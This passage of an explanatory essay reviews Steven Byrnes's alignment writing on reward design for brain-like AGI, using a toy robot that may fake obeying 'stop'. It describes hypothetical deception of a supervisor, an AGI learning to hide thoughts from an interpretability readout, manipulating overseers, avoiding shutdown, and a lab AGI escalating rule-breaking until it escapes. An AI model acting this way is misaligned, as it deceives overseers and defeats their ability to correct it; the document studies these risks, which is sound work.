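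Suppose the value function has one weight for the concept "spider" and another for "in view", and that seeing a spider brings a reward of −1. After enough sightings, each weight is −0.5, so the value function rates an unseen spider at −0.5. If only the detector can produce reward, then each time you believe a spider is there but can't see it, the reward is 0, and the error moves the "spider" weight toward 0. Further sightings move the "in view" weight toward −1, so you eventually learn that you can solve the problem by closing your eyes.

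If we add a short-term predictor that learns from the detector only while a spider is in view, it ends up with the same two weights of −0.5. When you merely believe that a spider is nearby, the predictor outputs −0.5, and hardwired circuitry passes this on as real reward. The value function's rating of −0.5 is now correct, so no error pushes it back toward zero.

| | Rating of a spider in view | Rating of an unseen spider |
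|---|---|---|
| After the first sightings | −1 | −0.5 |
| Later, if only the detector produces reward | −1 | 0 |
| Later, if the predictor also produces reward | −1 | −0.5 |

Byrnes calls this generalization upstream of the reward, meaning that it changes the reward itself. Generalization downstream of the reward happens in the value function and is a guess about future reward, which experience can correct. *Reward Function Design* points out that upstream generalization can extend a reward for doing something, so that the agent is also rewarded for having the idea of doing it.

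For deference, the steps might go like this:

1. The programmer says "stop", the robot halts, and she is pleased. The hardwired circuit produces reward.
2. Because she is present, a predictor is free to learn. It learns which concepts were active, such as "she wants me to stop" and "I stop".
3. That night the robot is alone with a tray that she asked it to leave until morning. It considers leaving the tray, and much the same concepts become active.
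4. The predictor fires and the circuit turns its output into reward. The value function comes to favor the thought of leaving the tray alone.

The robot now gets reward for an idea of deferring that no sensor could have detected. But the predictor might equally have learned "I look as if I am stopping", since that concept was active at the same moments. Upstream generalization extends whatever the predictor has learned, whether or not the programmer intended it.

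### Omega and the aliens

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show what a reward for thoughts can do. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will slightly annoy an alien who lives too far away to exchange signals with him, and 100,000 people will never catch HIV. Byrnes would press the button, even though nobody would ever find out.

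Each day, Omega returns with a worse offer. On the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea. Again, nobody would ever know, and he would refuse.

Byrnes compares this with an AGI in a lab that has a behaviorist reward. It gets away with breaking a minor rule and benefits, then gets away with something slightly worse, until it is ready to escape. Like him, it gets a series of increasingly harmful opportunities that carry no risk of punishment. But he says pressing the button has a downside for him, because thinking about the aliens suffering makes him feel bad as immediately as stubbing his toe would. His detectors cannot be responsible, since he has never seen the aliens, and they may have no faces and communicate by gurgling. The feeling must come from a predictor that learned from people and now responds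 to his belief about the aliens.

Byrnes first attributed much of this to when the predictor learns. It updates only when people are present, so thinking about absent people doesn't gradually teach it to ignore them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stands by that description but no longer concludes from it that pausing updates makes an agent less ruthless. He now thinks that a pause by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The aliens are protected because the reward targets the right thing, his belief about whether they are happy.

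Suppose the programmer catches the robot sorting in the next room, penalizes it, and then pauses all further updates to its desires. The robot might avoid that room from then on, even when she sends it there, and still fake stops everywhere else. The pause would have preserved a lesson about one room, whereas a reward that depended on whether the robot believed it was doing as she asked would apply in every room. Pausing cannot correct a bad lesson, though it can still be useful, as when it kept the spider predictor from unlearning its response to unseen spiders.

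The thought experiment is weak evidence about people in general, because it reports what one person thinks he would do. It also gives him no chance to avoid learning about the aliens, whereas many of the students who could hide a stranger's payments from themselves did so. But it does identify a real advantage over punishment: the robot cannot doubt that it is pretending in the way it can doubt that anyone will catch it.

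This changes the earlier comparison between stopping, which was worth 9, and pretending, which was worth 14 − 34q, where q was the chance of getting caught. Suppose the robot's awareness that it is pretending costs it B:

V(pretend) = 14 − 34q − B

If B is 6, pretending is worth at most 8, so stopping is better even when q is zero. No penalty for getting caught could achieve that. B only has to exceed the value of finishing the tray, which was 5, but a job worth 500 would need a B above 500. B also has to apply whenever the robot is pretending, so the code needs a reliable way to detect that the robot believes it is pretending.

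### From imagined approval to pride

Deferring is something the agent itself does, unlike the aliens' happiness, which is out in the world. A reward for deferring therefore has to depend on the agent's thoughts about its own conduct. Byrnes thinks people have such a reward, which they experience as pride.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains this with the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, and he can think of a trick that would convince Hugh that he is honest. The trick might well work on the real Hugh next week, but while Alex is still considering it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. This makes Alex feel bad immediately, and the plan loses its appeal.

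Here the imagined Hugh evaluates plans before the agent can manipulate anyone, as Demski wanted a person's present judgment to do. Paul Christiano hoped to build agents like this using iterated distillation and amplification, the "IDA" of the title. Byrnes doubts that the method would work very well, but he sees the feeling of pride as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can judge its plans this way.

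Pride attaches to the present act because of when the reward comes. The value function credits whatever the agent was thinking just before the reward. Hugh's real praise comes after Alex has made an impression, so Alex learns to seek situations that end in praise, which deception can also produce. Imagined praise comes while Alex is thinking about the act, before it has had any results. This makes honesty attractive in itself, and no later success can make up for the discomfort of planning a lie.

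Consequentialist desires are about how things turn out, and pride is only partly consequentialist. *Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. He is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. Byrnes once sketched an AI that would score each plan on its result and on how well it fitted the idea that people remain in control, then choose a plan that did well on both. Pride in deferring could supply the second score.

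People can be proud of how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Because a cartoon character doesn't exist, people who want to live up to one don't try to brainwash it into approving of them. This seems like good evidence that some pride is not a strategy for winning approval.

The same drive also produces ordinary consequentialist desires, such as wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, and those can lead to lying. Alex might still trick Hugh if he had strong enough reasons. One commenter suggested that Alex's reluctance could come from knowing that Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. Another could think of nobody in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters. Byrnes replied to the second commenter that some people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they are confident that nobody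 will find out or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. Occasional cases are enough for Byrnes because he wants to know what a brain can do, but a programmer would need it to happen every time.

Byrnes also thinks pride affects which of their desires people endorse. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire readers, she will tend to see the reading as part of who she is and the walks as a lapse, and the reverse if they admire walkers. Given the chance to change her motives, she would strengthen the one her friends admire. This could matter a great deal in a robot that could edit its own code, because a robot proud of deferring would have a reason to leave that motive unchanged.

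### Two routes to pride

The programmer would have to make the robot proud of the right thing. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways someone called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur.

In the first case, which is person-first, Bob's best friends or favorite celebrities love wine and admire people who know about it. Bob finds their approval rewarding, then finds it rewarding to imagine it, and eventually takes pride in his expertise.

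The second is desire-first. Bob loves the taste of wine. When he meets other people who are excited about it, their company excites him, and he comes to admire them. Imagining their approval then makes him proud to be a wine lover.

Byrnes suspects that the desire-first route also works because Bob's delight in wine affects his sense of how other people feel when he talks about it. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be an unreliable basis for an AGI's motives, because a clever system would soon correct the mistake. He now leans toward some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which would be more likely to persist as the system became cleverer. He is still quite uncertain about this and considers it an important question.

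With the person-first route, the programmer can choose whose approval counts but has little control over what the robot does to get it. A robot that wants Hugh's approval may have earned it honestly on some occasions and by flattery on others. The only thing those occasions share is that Hugh expressed approval. Byrnes therefore expects this route to produce an AGI that wants to come across well and is willing to lie to do so. The choice of people may also be hard to sustain. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to care about the approval of its fellow AIs instead of people's.

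Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, and would use it to make an AGI dislike being confused and love gaining insight. Such an AGI might come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, which is how he thinks he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. The benefit comes from that pride. Disliking confusion would not make an AGI safe by itself, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion.

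This is less useful to someone who wants deference. A robot that loved insight might welcome being told that it had misjudged a part and become proud of taking such corrections well. But it usually learns nothing from an order to stop with ten parts left, so this pride gives it no reason to obey. The desire-first route would lead to deference only if the robot innately enjoyed something about being stopped, and Byrnes does not suggest what that could be. That leaves the programmer with the person-first route, which Byrnes trusts less.

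He admits that his favored plan is odd. If he knew about AI but nothing about people, he says, he would never have proposed making an AI honest by combining social drives, a love of resolving confusion and an unexplained kind of cross-talk. Part of him doubts that anything so convoluted would survive new technology or extreme differences in power, but he also hopes that it is one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet. There might also be a third route, available only for AGI, in which programmers find the relevant concepts and intervene directly.

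### Why beliefs and desires must learn separately

All of this requires the reward code to keep reading the robot's thoughts correctly while the robot learns from the resulting rewards. Many people who work on AI safety think training an AI on readings of its thoughts is a terrible idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would no longer be able to tell what their AI is thinking when they most need to know.

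Byrnes agrees with them about language models, but he defends a brain-like version of "interpretability in the loop" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The term means that some readout of a system's internal activity feeds into its reward or training objective. The readout can be anything that turns activity into a number, from a simple classifier to a team of researchers who pause the system and study it for a week.

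A small calculation shows both the danger and his answer to it. Suppose that either of two concepts, with strengths c and d, could represent the fact that the robot is still sorting next door, and that the readout covers only c. To predict correctly that the tray will be full by morning, the robot needs c + d = 1. Neither strength can fall below zero. Now let a single training process adjust both of them to make this quantity as small as possible:

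L = (1 − c − d)² + λ · c

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty for the thought that the readout detects. If the robot starts with c at 1 and d at 0, its predictions are perfect but it incurs a penalty of λ. Training therefore shifts the information from c to d until c is 0, d is 1 and both terms are zero. The robot still has the information that it is sorting next door, but the readout no longer detects it. This happens for any positive λ.

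The brain-like design has separate learning rules for the world model and the value function. The world model adjusts c and d only to reduce the prediction error, which is already zero, so c stays at 1. The penalty trains the value function to give plans that involve c a lower rating. The robot becomes less willing to sort next door, but as Byrnes notes, neither rule directly pushes it to disguise the thought.

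He needs to separate the signals that train the two parts. The weights that form the beliefs must learn from errors in predicting sensory input, and neither the reward nor the readout may adjust them directly. Reward may adjust only the weights that turn beliefs into ratings. By the same reasoning, reward should not train the readout, or the readout might learn to report whatever earns reward.

Even if the robot learns beliefs and desires by separate rules, its desires will still affect where it looks and what it thinks about, and so what it comes to believe. These indirect influences can cause trouble, and Byrnes does not claim that separate learning rules remove them.

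He has also qualified the claim about direct pressure. In a note added in February 2026, he considers an AGI that already has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the readout. If it happens to try the other one, the reward will reinforce that choice. A plan that only partly avoids the readout might also earn slightly more reward than usual, and the AGI could then learn in small steps to avoid the readout completely, much as the robot could drift from X to X + ε. Prediction errors will not create an undetectable plan, but reward can reinforce one that turns up by chance. So a reward based on the agent's beliefs can still teach it to disguise them, although it won't necessarily do so.

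One commenter wondered whether the human readout is very robust because knowing how other people feel is so useful. Byrnes answered that usefulness keeps the belief accurate but doesn't keep it connected to the reward. He suggests that some autistic adults found their reactions to other people overwhelming as children and learned not to trigger them. They may know that someone is angry without having the usual gut reaction. This is speculation, but the calculation above shows a similar separation. The robot's knowledge was intact after training, but the readout no longer reflected it.

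The defense also depends on Byrnes's forecast that AGI programmers will build beliefs and desires as two separate learned structures. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he notes that alignment researcher John Wentworth expects a single larger structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, reward would adjust the same structure that the readout examines, as it does in a language model. A commenter proposed using gradient routing to confine these updates to the parts of a network that hold its desires, but added that it isn't clear that such parts exist.

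### Who labels the thoughts

Even a readout that training could never undermine would be useless until someone connected it to the right thought. The programmer might try to label the robot's thoughts herself. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI running at human speed could have about ten thoughts a second. That makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day, and labeling them at one minute each would take her 600 working days. But he expects such systems to run 10 to 100 times faster than people, and to number in the millions before long.

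She couldn't read most of the thoughts anyway. Byrnes compares the task to judging how well the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is playing from a list of the connections in his brain.

A reader objected that nobody would have to work with raw activity, since short-term predictors could translate each thought into terms people understand. Byrnes agreed and revised his text. The predictors could fill in a scorecard for each thought, with entries for qualities such as honesty. Since people already know that honesty is good, simple code could grade the scorecards instead of a person, at any speed. The programmer would then need to supply labels only to train the predictors.

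Deference, unlike pleasure, has no hardwired signal to supply those labels, so she would have to find occasions when she was sure what the robot was thinking. She could order it to pretend to stop, and then she could label its thoughts as pretending. But a robot that pretends on her orders is obeying her, so its thoughts may differ from those of a robot that is deceiving her. She could also use stops from early in training, when the robot was too clumsy to fake one, although its concepts would change a lot afterward.

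Giving the job to another AGI doesn't solve the problem either. Byrnes doubts that one AGI could follow the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time. A tower of AGIs, each supervising a slightly more capable one above it, would still need one at the bottom that people had made safe by some other method.

Unfamiliar concepts are harder to handle than speed, because a learned imitation of the programmer would know no more physics than she does. One commenter on the "Act-based" essay suggested rewarding the AGI for explaining new concepts until the imitation understood them, since the AGI must have built them from simpler ones. This might work for many concepts, but it would also reward explanations that were merely convincing.

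Pride may avoid part of this difficulty. Byrnes points out that a string theorist can be guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of his conduct, although neither could assess his physics. Similarly, the robot's imagined programmer would only have to judge whether the robot was being open with her and doing as she asked, not whether its plan was good science. That is much easier, but she would sometimes need to understand the plan to do it. For example, if the robot leaves out an equation, she cannot tell whether it is hiding something unless she knows what the equation means.

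The commenter who could think of nobody driven mainly by fictional approval also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it differed from what is actually good. An imagined supervisor objects only when the robot expects her to, so she can't correct the robot when it misjudges her, as a real supervisor could. Byrnes replied that the essay contains no plan for alignment and that he doesn't have one. He studies pride to learn how the motive works, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds and then built something that looked nothing like a bird.

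## Whether a reward for thoughts can itself be gamed

Suppose the programmer adds a readout of the robot's beliefs to its reward code. The code now adds 6 when the readout detects "I am deferring" and subtracts 6 when it detects the opposite. Before the change, stopping was worth 9, and pretending to stop was worth 12.3 if she caught one pretense in twenty. Now stopping is worth 15 and pretending is worth 6.3, so the robot has a reason to stop even though she would rarely catch it pretending.

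This works only while the readout recognizes a pretense. If m is the score that the readout gives to pretending, then:

V(stop) = 9 + 6 = 15

V(pretend) = 12.3 + m

A correct readout gives an m of −6. If m rises above 2.7, pretending becomes the better choice again.

The readout can be quite inaccurate before pretending wins. Suppose it estimates a probability p that the robot is deferring, and m = 6 · (2p − 1). Then pretending wins only if the readout assigns it a p above 72.5 percent. Making the reward ten times larger raises that threshold to about 97 percent. But a larger reward helps only if the readout scores real stops higher than fake ones. If it scores the fakes higher, increasing the reward makes pretending more attractive.

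### Thoughts worth having for their own sake

If the code checks the readout every second and gives a reward of 6 each time, the robot can earn 360 in a minute by standing still and thinking about how deferential it is, compared with only 5 for finishing the tray. A robot that earned most of its reward this way would also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

People occasionally do something similar. In a dialogue in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that a favorite cartoon character can compliment them, and an optimist answers that this is very uncommon. The programmer can prevent the daydreaming by having the code check the readout only once per order, when the robot decides what to do.

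It would be more dangerous if the robot persuaded itself that it was deferring while it went on sorting in the next room. Byrnes answered a similar worry in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He argued that a plan to deceive oneself is itself a thought, so the current value function rates it before it is carried out. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain will blow it up won't want to tape a white paper circle to her ceiling and train herself to believe it is the moon, because that would leave the real moon unprotected. Similarly, a robot considering self-deception would have to think about the disobedience it wanted to hide, and the readout would penalize that thought.

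A commenter replied that people fail at this all the time. Someone who values harmony among her friends may avoid every argument, so their quarrels never end. If you tell her that this isn't harmony, she will judge your advice by the same idea of harmony you are criticizing. Byrnes agreed that an AGI could fail this way too.

The robot could fail like this without planning to. It might think of its work next door as "disobeying her" or as "getting the parts ready for her", and both descriptions may be partly true. The second gets more reward, so it persists. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues for separate learning rules for beliefs and desires. These rules keep reward from changing the robot's beliefs directly, but its desires still affect which beliefs it thinks about. The programmer could have the readout look for a plain fact,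 such as "she said stop and my arms are moving", instead of the robot's overall opinion of its conduct. That would be harder for the robot to reinterpret, but it would cover only the kinds of disobedience she had thought to list.

### A readout for seeming deferential

When the robot halts in front of the programmer, it believes that it is stopping, and it also believes that she thinks so. A readout trained on such occasions might respond to either belief, or to both. Suppose each belief counts as +1 when the robot holds it and −1 when the robot believes the opposite. The readout multiplies the robot's belief about itself by a and its belief about her by b, where a and b add up to 6. A real stop in front of her scores 6 however the readout divides the weight. In a successful pretense, the robot knows that it is not stopping but believes that she thinks it is, so:

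m = b − a

With an even split, m is 0 and pretending is worth 12.3, which is still less than 15. Pretending is worth more than 15 only if b is above 4.35, or about 73 percent of the total, so a readout that is half wrong would still protect her in this example. The margin shrinks if she gets worse at catching the robot. If she never catches it, pretending is the better choice once b exceeds 3.5.

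These weights are hard to set correctly because of what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. Programmers could look for an AGI's concept of human flourishing by showing it videos and noting which neurons become active when someone says the words. But to find "I am being corrigible and helpful", they would have to observe the AGI while it was sincerely corrigible, and its behavior would look the same if it were pretending. Even the video method could pick out the wrong concept, such as "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video". Byrnes suggests studying when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to.

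The programmer could also create situations where the two beliefs differ. For example, she could leave the building, turn off every camera the robot knows about, and order the robot to stop by radio while a hidden sensor records its arms. If the robot stops, it knows it is stopping but has no reason to think she knows. Labeling these stops as deference would raise a and lower b. This would work best early in training, before the robot suspects hidden sensors. Once it does, it will expect her to find out, and the two beliefs will again occur together.

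### When the concept of deference changes

A readout that starts out tracking the right concept can still go wrong later. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the agent learns and thinks. When an action fits some of these associations well and others badly, the reward depends on which ones the readout uses. His example for corrigibility is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which might help the man but might also go strongly against his wishes.

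A milder case could arise with the tray. At first, "doing what she says" and "doing what she would want" always coincide. Then the robot learns that she often regrets her orders. Suppose the readout gives a weight of 4.5 to "doing what she would want" and 1.5 to "doing what she says". If the robot secretly finishes a tray because it thinks she would want it finished, the readout scores this at 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. That is enough to make pretending worthwhile, and the robot may sincerely consider it deference.

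People deal with new cases by thinking about them from several angles and noticing how they feel, which brings in their social instincts. Byrnes thinks an AGI that had only a stored concept would have no comparable reactions to guide it. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones it doesn't value yet, and become indifferent to people.

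He thinks we tend to underestimate this problem because words such as "flourishing" and "helpfulness" partly mean "good". When you judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, you are largely judging whether it seems good to you. The concept seems to extend reliably to new cases because you are applying your whole moral sense to them.

Some commenters on the essay thought that concepts learned from culture might extend well enough. One argued that morality comes only partly from innate instincts, and that much of it comes from culture, including deliberate reasoning. Before the 18th century, almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw it every day. The commenter would rather have the world run by something with the morality of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human. Another guessed that if Byrnes spent a day thinking about possible futures, his judgments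 would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4 than to those of most people.

Byrnes repeated that current language models owe their good behavior to imitating people. He also thinks that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He isn't reassured by a language model's sensible opinions about science fiction, because people have already written so much of it. He has in mind changes as great as those between ancient Egypt and today. The first commenter pointed out that by Egyptian standards we are very bad at worshipping Ra, so it isn't clear that people extend old moral ideas well. Byrnes later wrote that he might have been thinking in the wrong way about the problem with words like "flourishing".

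The commenters make a good case that a robot could learn from culture what deference requires in unfamiliar situations, because people have written a great deal about orders, delegation and conscience. But knowing how people would extend the concept doesn't give the robot a reason to value deference in that extended sense, and the readout still has to track the concept as it changes.

It is also unclear how bad the failures would be. Some researchers expect human extinction, while others expect an AGI that goes wrong gradually or makes philosophical mistakes. Byrnes leans toward the worse outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

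### Confused ideas about choice

The concept of deference may also rest on a mistake. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that our idea of manipulation depends on an unscientific idea of free will. We intuitively treat a person's choices as starting with her, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say he manipulated you. Corrigibility and obedience depend on the same idea, because they require what happens to come from the supervisor's will, not from an AI's will acting through her.

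An AGI that understood people well would see causes behind every choice they made. It might predict the programmer's next order from how well she had slept and how it had worded its last report. Any wording would influence her, so none would leave the decision entirely to her. Byrnes compares the AGI's situation to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to talk about letting the rocks fulfill themselves. As the AGI's model of her improved, the idea of respecting her choice would mean less to it.

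A readout for manipulation might then miss the robot's manipulation of her. Byrnes observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly use that skill and call it counsel, inspiration or leadership. Popular books on the skill likewise describe it as winning friends and influencing people rather than as manipulation.

A mistaken intuition can be harmless if people ignore it when they make plans. The moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, but someone who has that impression can still plan lunar missions at NASA, because she uses physics instead. Similarly, a robot could keep an intuitive idea of manipulation but make its plans with a better theory of psychology that doesn't include that idea.

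Several commenters thought Byrnes was giving up too much. One suggested redefining wanting using control theory, in which a system controls for something if it acts to reduce the difference between the actual state and a target. Corrigibility could then be a coherent concept after all. Byrnes agreed that a well-defined concept can capture many of the associations of a confused one. Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will: one party says something false or incomplete, and the other forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first party's preferences.

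By that definition, a robot that sorts next door while the programmer thinks it has stopped is clearly deceiving her. However well it understands psychology, it knows that its arms are moving and that she believes they are not. Byrnes's argument is therefore a weak objection to a readout meant to detect faked stops, though it is a stronger objection to one meant to detect whether the robot is influencing when she says "stop".

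The new reward gives the robot more to gain by getting her to interrupt it, because a stop is now worth 15 instead of 9, while finishing the tray undisturbed is still worth 5. One remedy would be to make the robot indifferent to what she decides. Byrnes considers this for AGI in general and rejects it, because he wants an AGI to explain new and difficult ideas and doubts that it could do so without caring whether people understood. A robot that only sorts parts doesn't have to explain difficult ideas, so indifference might suit it better.

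A commenter proposed leaving the judgment to people. The AI would report anything its user might consider manipulative, and the user would approve or forbid it. Another commenter imagined an AI that wanted a future full of pink ponies and could use any persuasion that its user would not call manipulation at the time. Looking at this from outside, the commenter expected severe manipulation. The AI could keep the user from ever asking the question that would lead to shutting it off.

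### The updating dilemma

The programmer could correct many of these errors if she kept training the readout. But she would then face the dilemma Byrnes saw in labeling emotions. A readout that keeps learning eventually fails in new situations, while a frozen one loses its meaning.

A small calculation shows how continued training could ruin a good readout. Suppose she labels each episode according to what she thinks happened, so a pretense that she misses gets +6 and one that she catches gets −6. If q is the chance that she catches it, the readout's score for pretending moves toward the average label:

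m → 6 · (1 − q) − 6 · q = 6 − 12q

With q at 5 percent, m approaches 5.4, well above 2.7. If each pretense moves the score a twentieth of the way toward its label, a readout that starts at −6 passes 2.7 after about 29 pretenses, on average. At first the robot would rarely pretend, because it prefers to stop. But even with a perfect readout, it would pretend whenever finishing a job was worth more than about 14.

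Once the readout has adjusted to her mistakes, the robot gains by pretending at the original job whenever q is below about 10.9 percent. Without any readout, the threshold was 14.7 percent, so reading the robot's thoughts would give her little more protection than her sensors alone.

If she freezes the readout while it is still accurate, her mistakes can't corrupt it. But then nothing corrects it when the robot learns to distinguish what she says from what she would want.

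#### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the same choice for desires. Byrnes uses "over-sculpting" for training that makes an agent's desires fit the reward too closely, and "under-sculpting" for training that stops changing them too soon. Over-sculpting leads to specification gaming, but researchers can at least examine the reward function and work out which strategies would score highly. An under-sculpted agent is harder to predict because its desires depend on what it happened to learn before they stopped changing.

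Phobias are a human example of under-sculpting. In 2021 the writer Scott Alexander used the term "trapped priors" for beliefs or reactions that resist contrary evidence. Because the predictor for fear can set off the reaction it predicts, a fear of harmless garden spiders may survive thousands of encounters and fade only with carefully designed exposure therapy. A robot could get stuck in the same way if its readout had learned to treat questioning an order as disobedience. The thought of asking a question could trigger the penalty and confirm the mistake. The robot would then carry out orders it knew the programmer had misspoken.

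An agent can also prevent its own desires from changing. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is because his project would then fail. Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older. A commenter replied that ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

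The commenter also pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once, although the two terms suggest a safe middle between them. For example, the robot might have learned which stops the programmer fails to check and still have an outdated idea of what it means to obey her.

Byrnes admits that he repeatedly rejected an approach because of one side of the dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that people would face even if AGI were impossible, so it can't show that alignment has no solution. Values pose a related dilemma. Locking in "torture is bad" could block moral progress and make a system brittle, but if that value isn't locked in, nobody can say what the system will want after radical changes.

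Byrnes still leans toward continued updating, and would rely on the AGI's foresight to preserve the values it cares about. A commenter similarly suggested an AI that predicts where a change to itself would eventually lead and rejects the change if it leads to torture. Such foresight could prevent slow drift, but it would also protect bad values, so the commenter wanted a decent starting point and a separate motive to defer to human feedback.

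### Setting one value by hand

Programmers could find the concept of deference in the finished world model and set its value themselves, instead of training the AI to desire deference. Byrnes's 2023 plan was to do this with the concept of human flourishing. He compares it to hearing the coolest person you know announce that the moon is awesome. You come to value the moon, and then moon posters and trips to the moon, because thoughts that include the moon take on some of its value.

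The programmers would search the AGI for neurons that represent human flourishing and give that concept a very high value. They would then stop further changes to its desires, or at least keep this one from fading and any other from becoming as strong. They would have to do this after the AGI understood the concept but before it was able and willing to resist. They would also have to let it value useful habits, such as recharging its batteries, but no more than it values people. John Wentworth has proposed a similar plan.

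Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he had no strong reason to think the plan would work or that it would fail. He has since become more pessimistic, mainly because the concept would keep changing after the programmers set its value. For deference, finding the concept is a further difficulty, and the first-person problem is one reason he chose human flourishing as his example.

A more precise concept might not drift. Byrnes says it would have to stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful for protecting society against rogue AGIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions. "My motors are still" is precise, but a powerful robot that wanted nothing else might prevent anyone from ever starting them again.

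### Pride when nobody can object

Suppose the readout works and the robot takes pride in deferring. If that pride adds 6 for stopping and subtracts 6 for pretending to stop, the robot will stop even if the programmer can never catch it pretending. But the pride might depend on her having some chance of catching it.

The pessimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doubts that pride would last. He argues that Approval Reward gets people to cooperate because they have roughly equal power and can shame one another. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. People also tend to start behaving badly when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them.

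The optimist replies that people can live up to an imagined admirer who has no power over them, as Byrnes argued in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need occasional contact with real critics, engineers might find out why and build an AGI without that need. The pessimist thinks the need has deeper causes and points to the updating dilemma. If real approval never corrects imagined approval, the robot's idea of what would make the programmer proud can drift.

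The optimist also cites Byrnes's willingness to annoy people when he is sure he is right. A commenter suggested that the pessimist could explain this too, since being sure you are right may include expecting others to agree eventually.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was more pessimistic about people in general, and thought at least 1 to 5 percent of them would keep pressing Omega's button as the harm to the aliens grew. The commenter argued that people behave well partly because they depend on one another and because the police might catch them, and that when states and large companies escaped such limits, as in the colonization of Africa, they caused mass suffering. Byrnes agreed, and said he was claiming only that kindness without enforcement is possible. He had once asked a chatbot for rulers whom absolute power had not corrupted, and its suggestions included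 Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka and Nelson Mandela, though he admits he knows little about them. These rulers are weak evidence for the AGI case anyway, because they all still needed other people's cooperation.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop by the desire-first route. That route offers little to a programmer who wants deference.

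### Whether other desires crowd out deference

A more powerful robot would also have more to gain by disobeying. If the programmer can never catch it, pride that adds 6 for obeying and subtracts 6 for disobeying is enough to keep it obedient when finishing the job is worth 5, but not when the job is worth more than 12.

In an AGI with humanlike social drives, the competing desire might be generous. Sympathy Reward by itself could lead it to strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Pride in following social norms would prevent that, but the pessimist worries that the AGI could reach a similar outcome by gradually shifting the norms without ever violating the ones in force. Similarly, a robot rewarded for deference could obey every order while slowly persuading the programmer to stop giving inconvenient ones.

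The optimist answers that an AGI that cared about norms would notice itself shifting them and disapprove. The pessimist is not convinced, because human culture has drifted a long way without anyone intending it. The optimist attributes that drift to nobody being in charge of culture, and says a single dominant AGI could look ahead.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Pride was supposed to be safe because it isn't about outcomes, but now it is supposed to guard against a bad outcome centuries away. The optimist replies that people take pride in the whole story of their lives, so an AGI could find it appealing both to cooperate today and to help create a good future. The pessimist objects that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will give the future enough weight when they do.

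The optimist's best argument is that sympathy overwhelms everything else if it is extremely strong and does nothing if it is extremely weak, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking over. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting, and that a balance that works for a weak AGI could fail when it has much more to gain. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle, but he still considers it a real way for the plan to fail.

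The commenter who doubted that the two kinds of sculpting have a safe middle described another weakness of pride. Someone who walks to work through a smelly passage will happily wear a mask, because disliking the smell doesn't make her want to keep smelling it. If the robot's pride works the same way, the robot will feel bad only when it notices that it is pretending, and its other desires will favor not noticing. For example, it might hand the tray to another machine and avoid thinking about what happens next. A preference about the whole course of events, such as never misleading the programmer, would count against that plan from the start. The commenter thought such a preference would be better, but saw no guarantee that the robot would interpret "misleading" as intended or give the preference enough weight.

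### Where Byrnes now ranks deference

As of July 2026, Byrnes's favorite alternative to corrigibility is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem worse to him.

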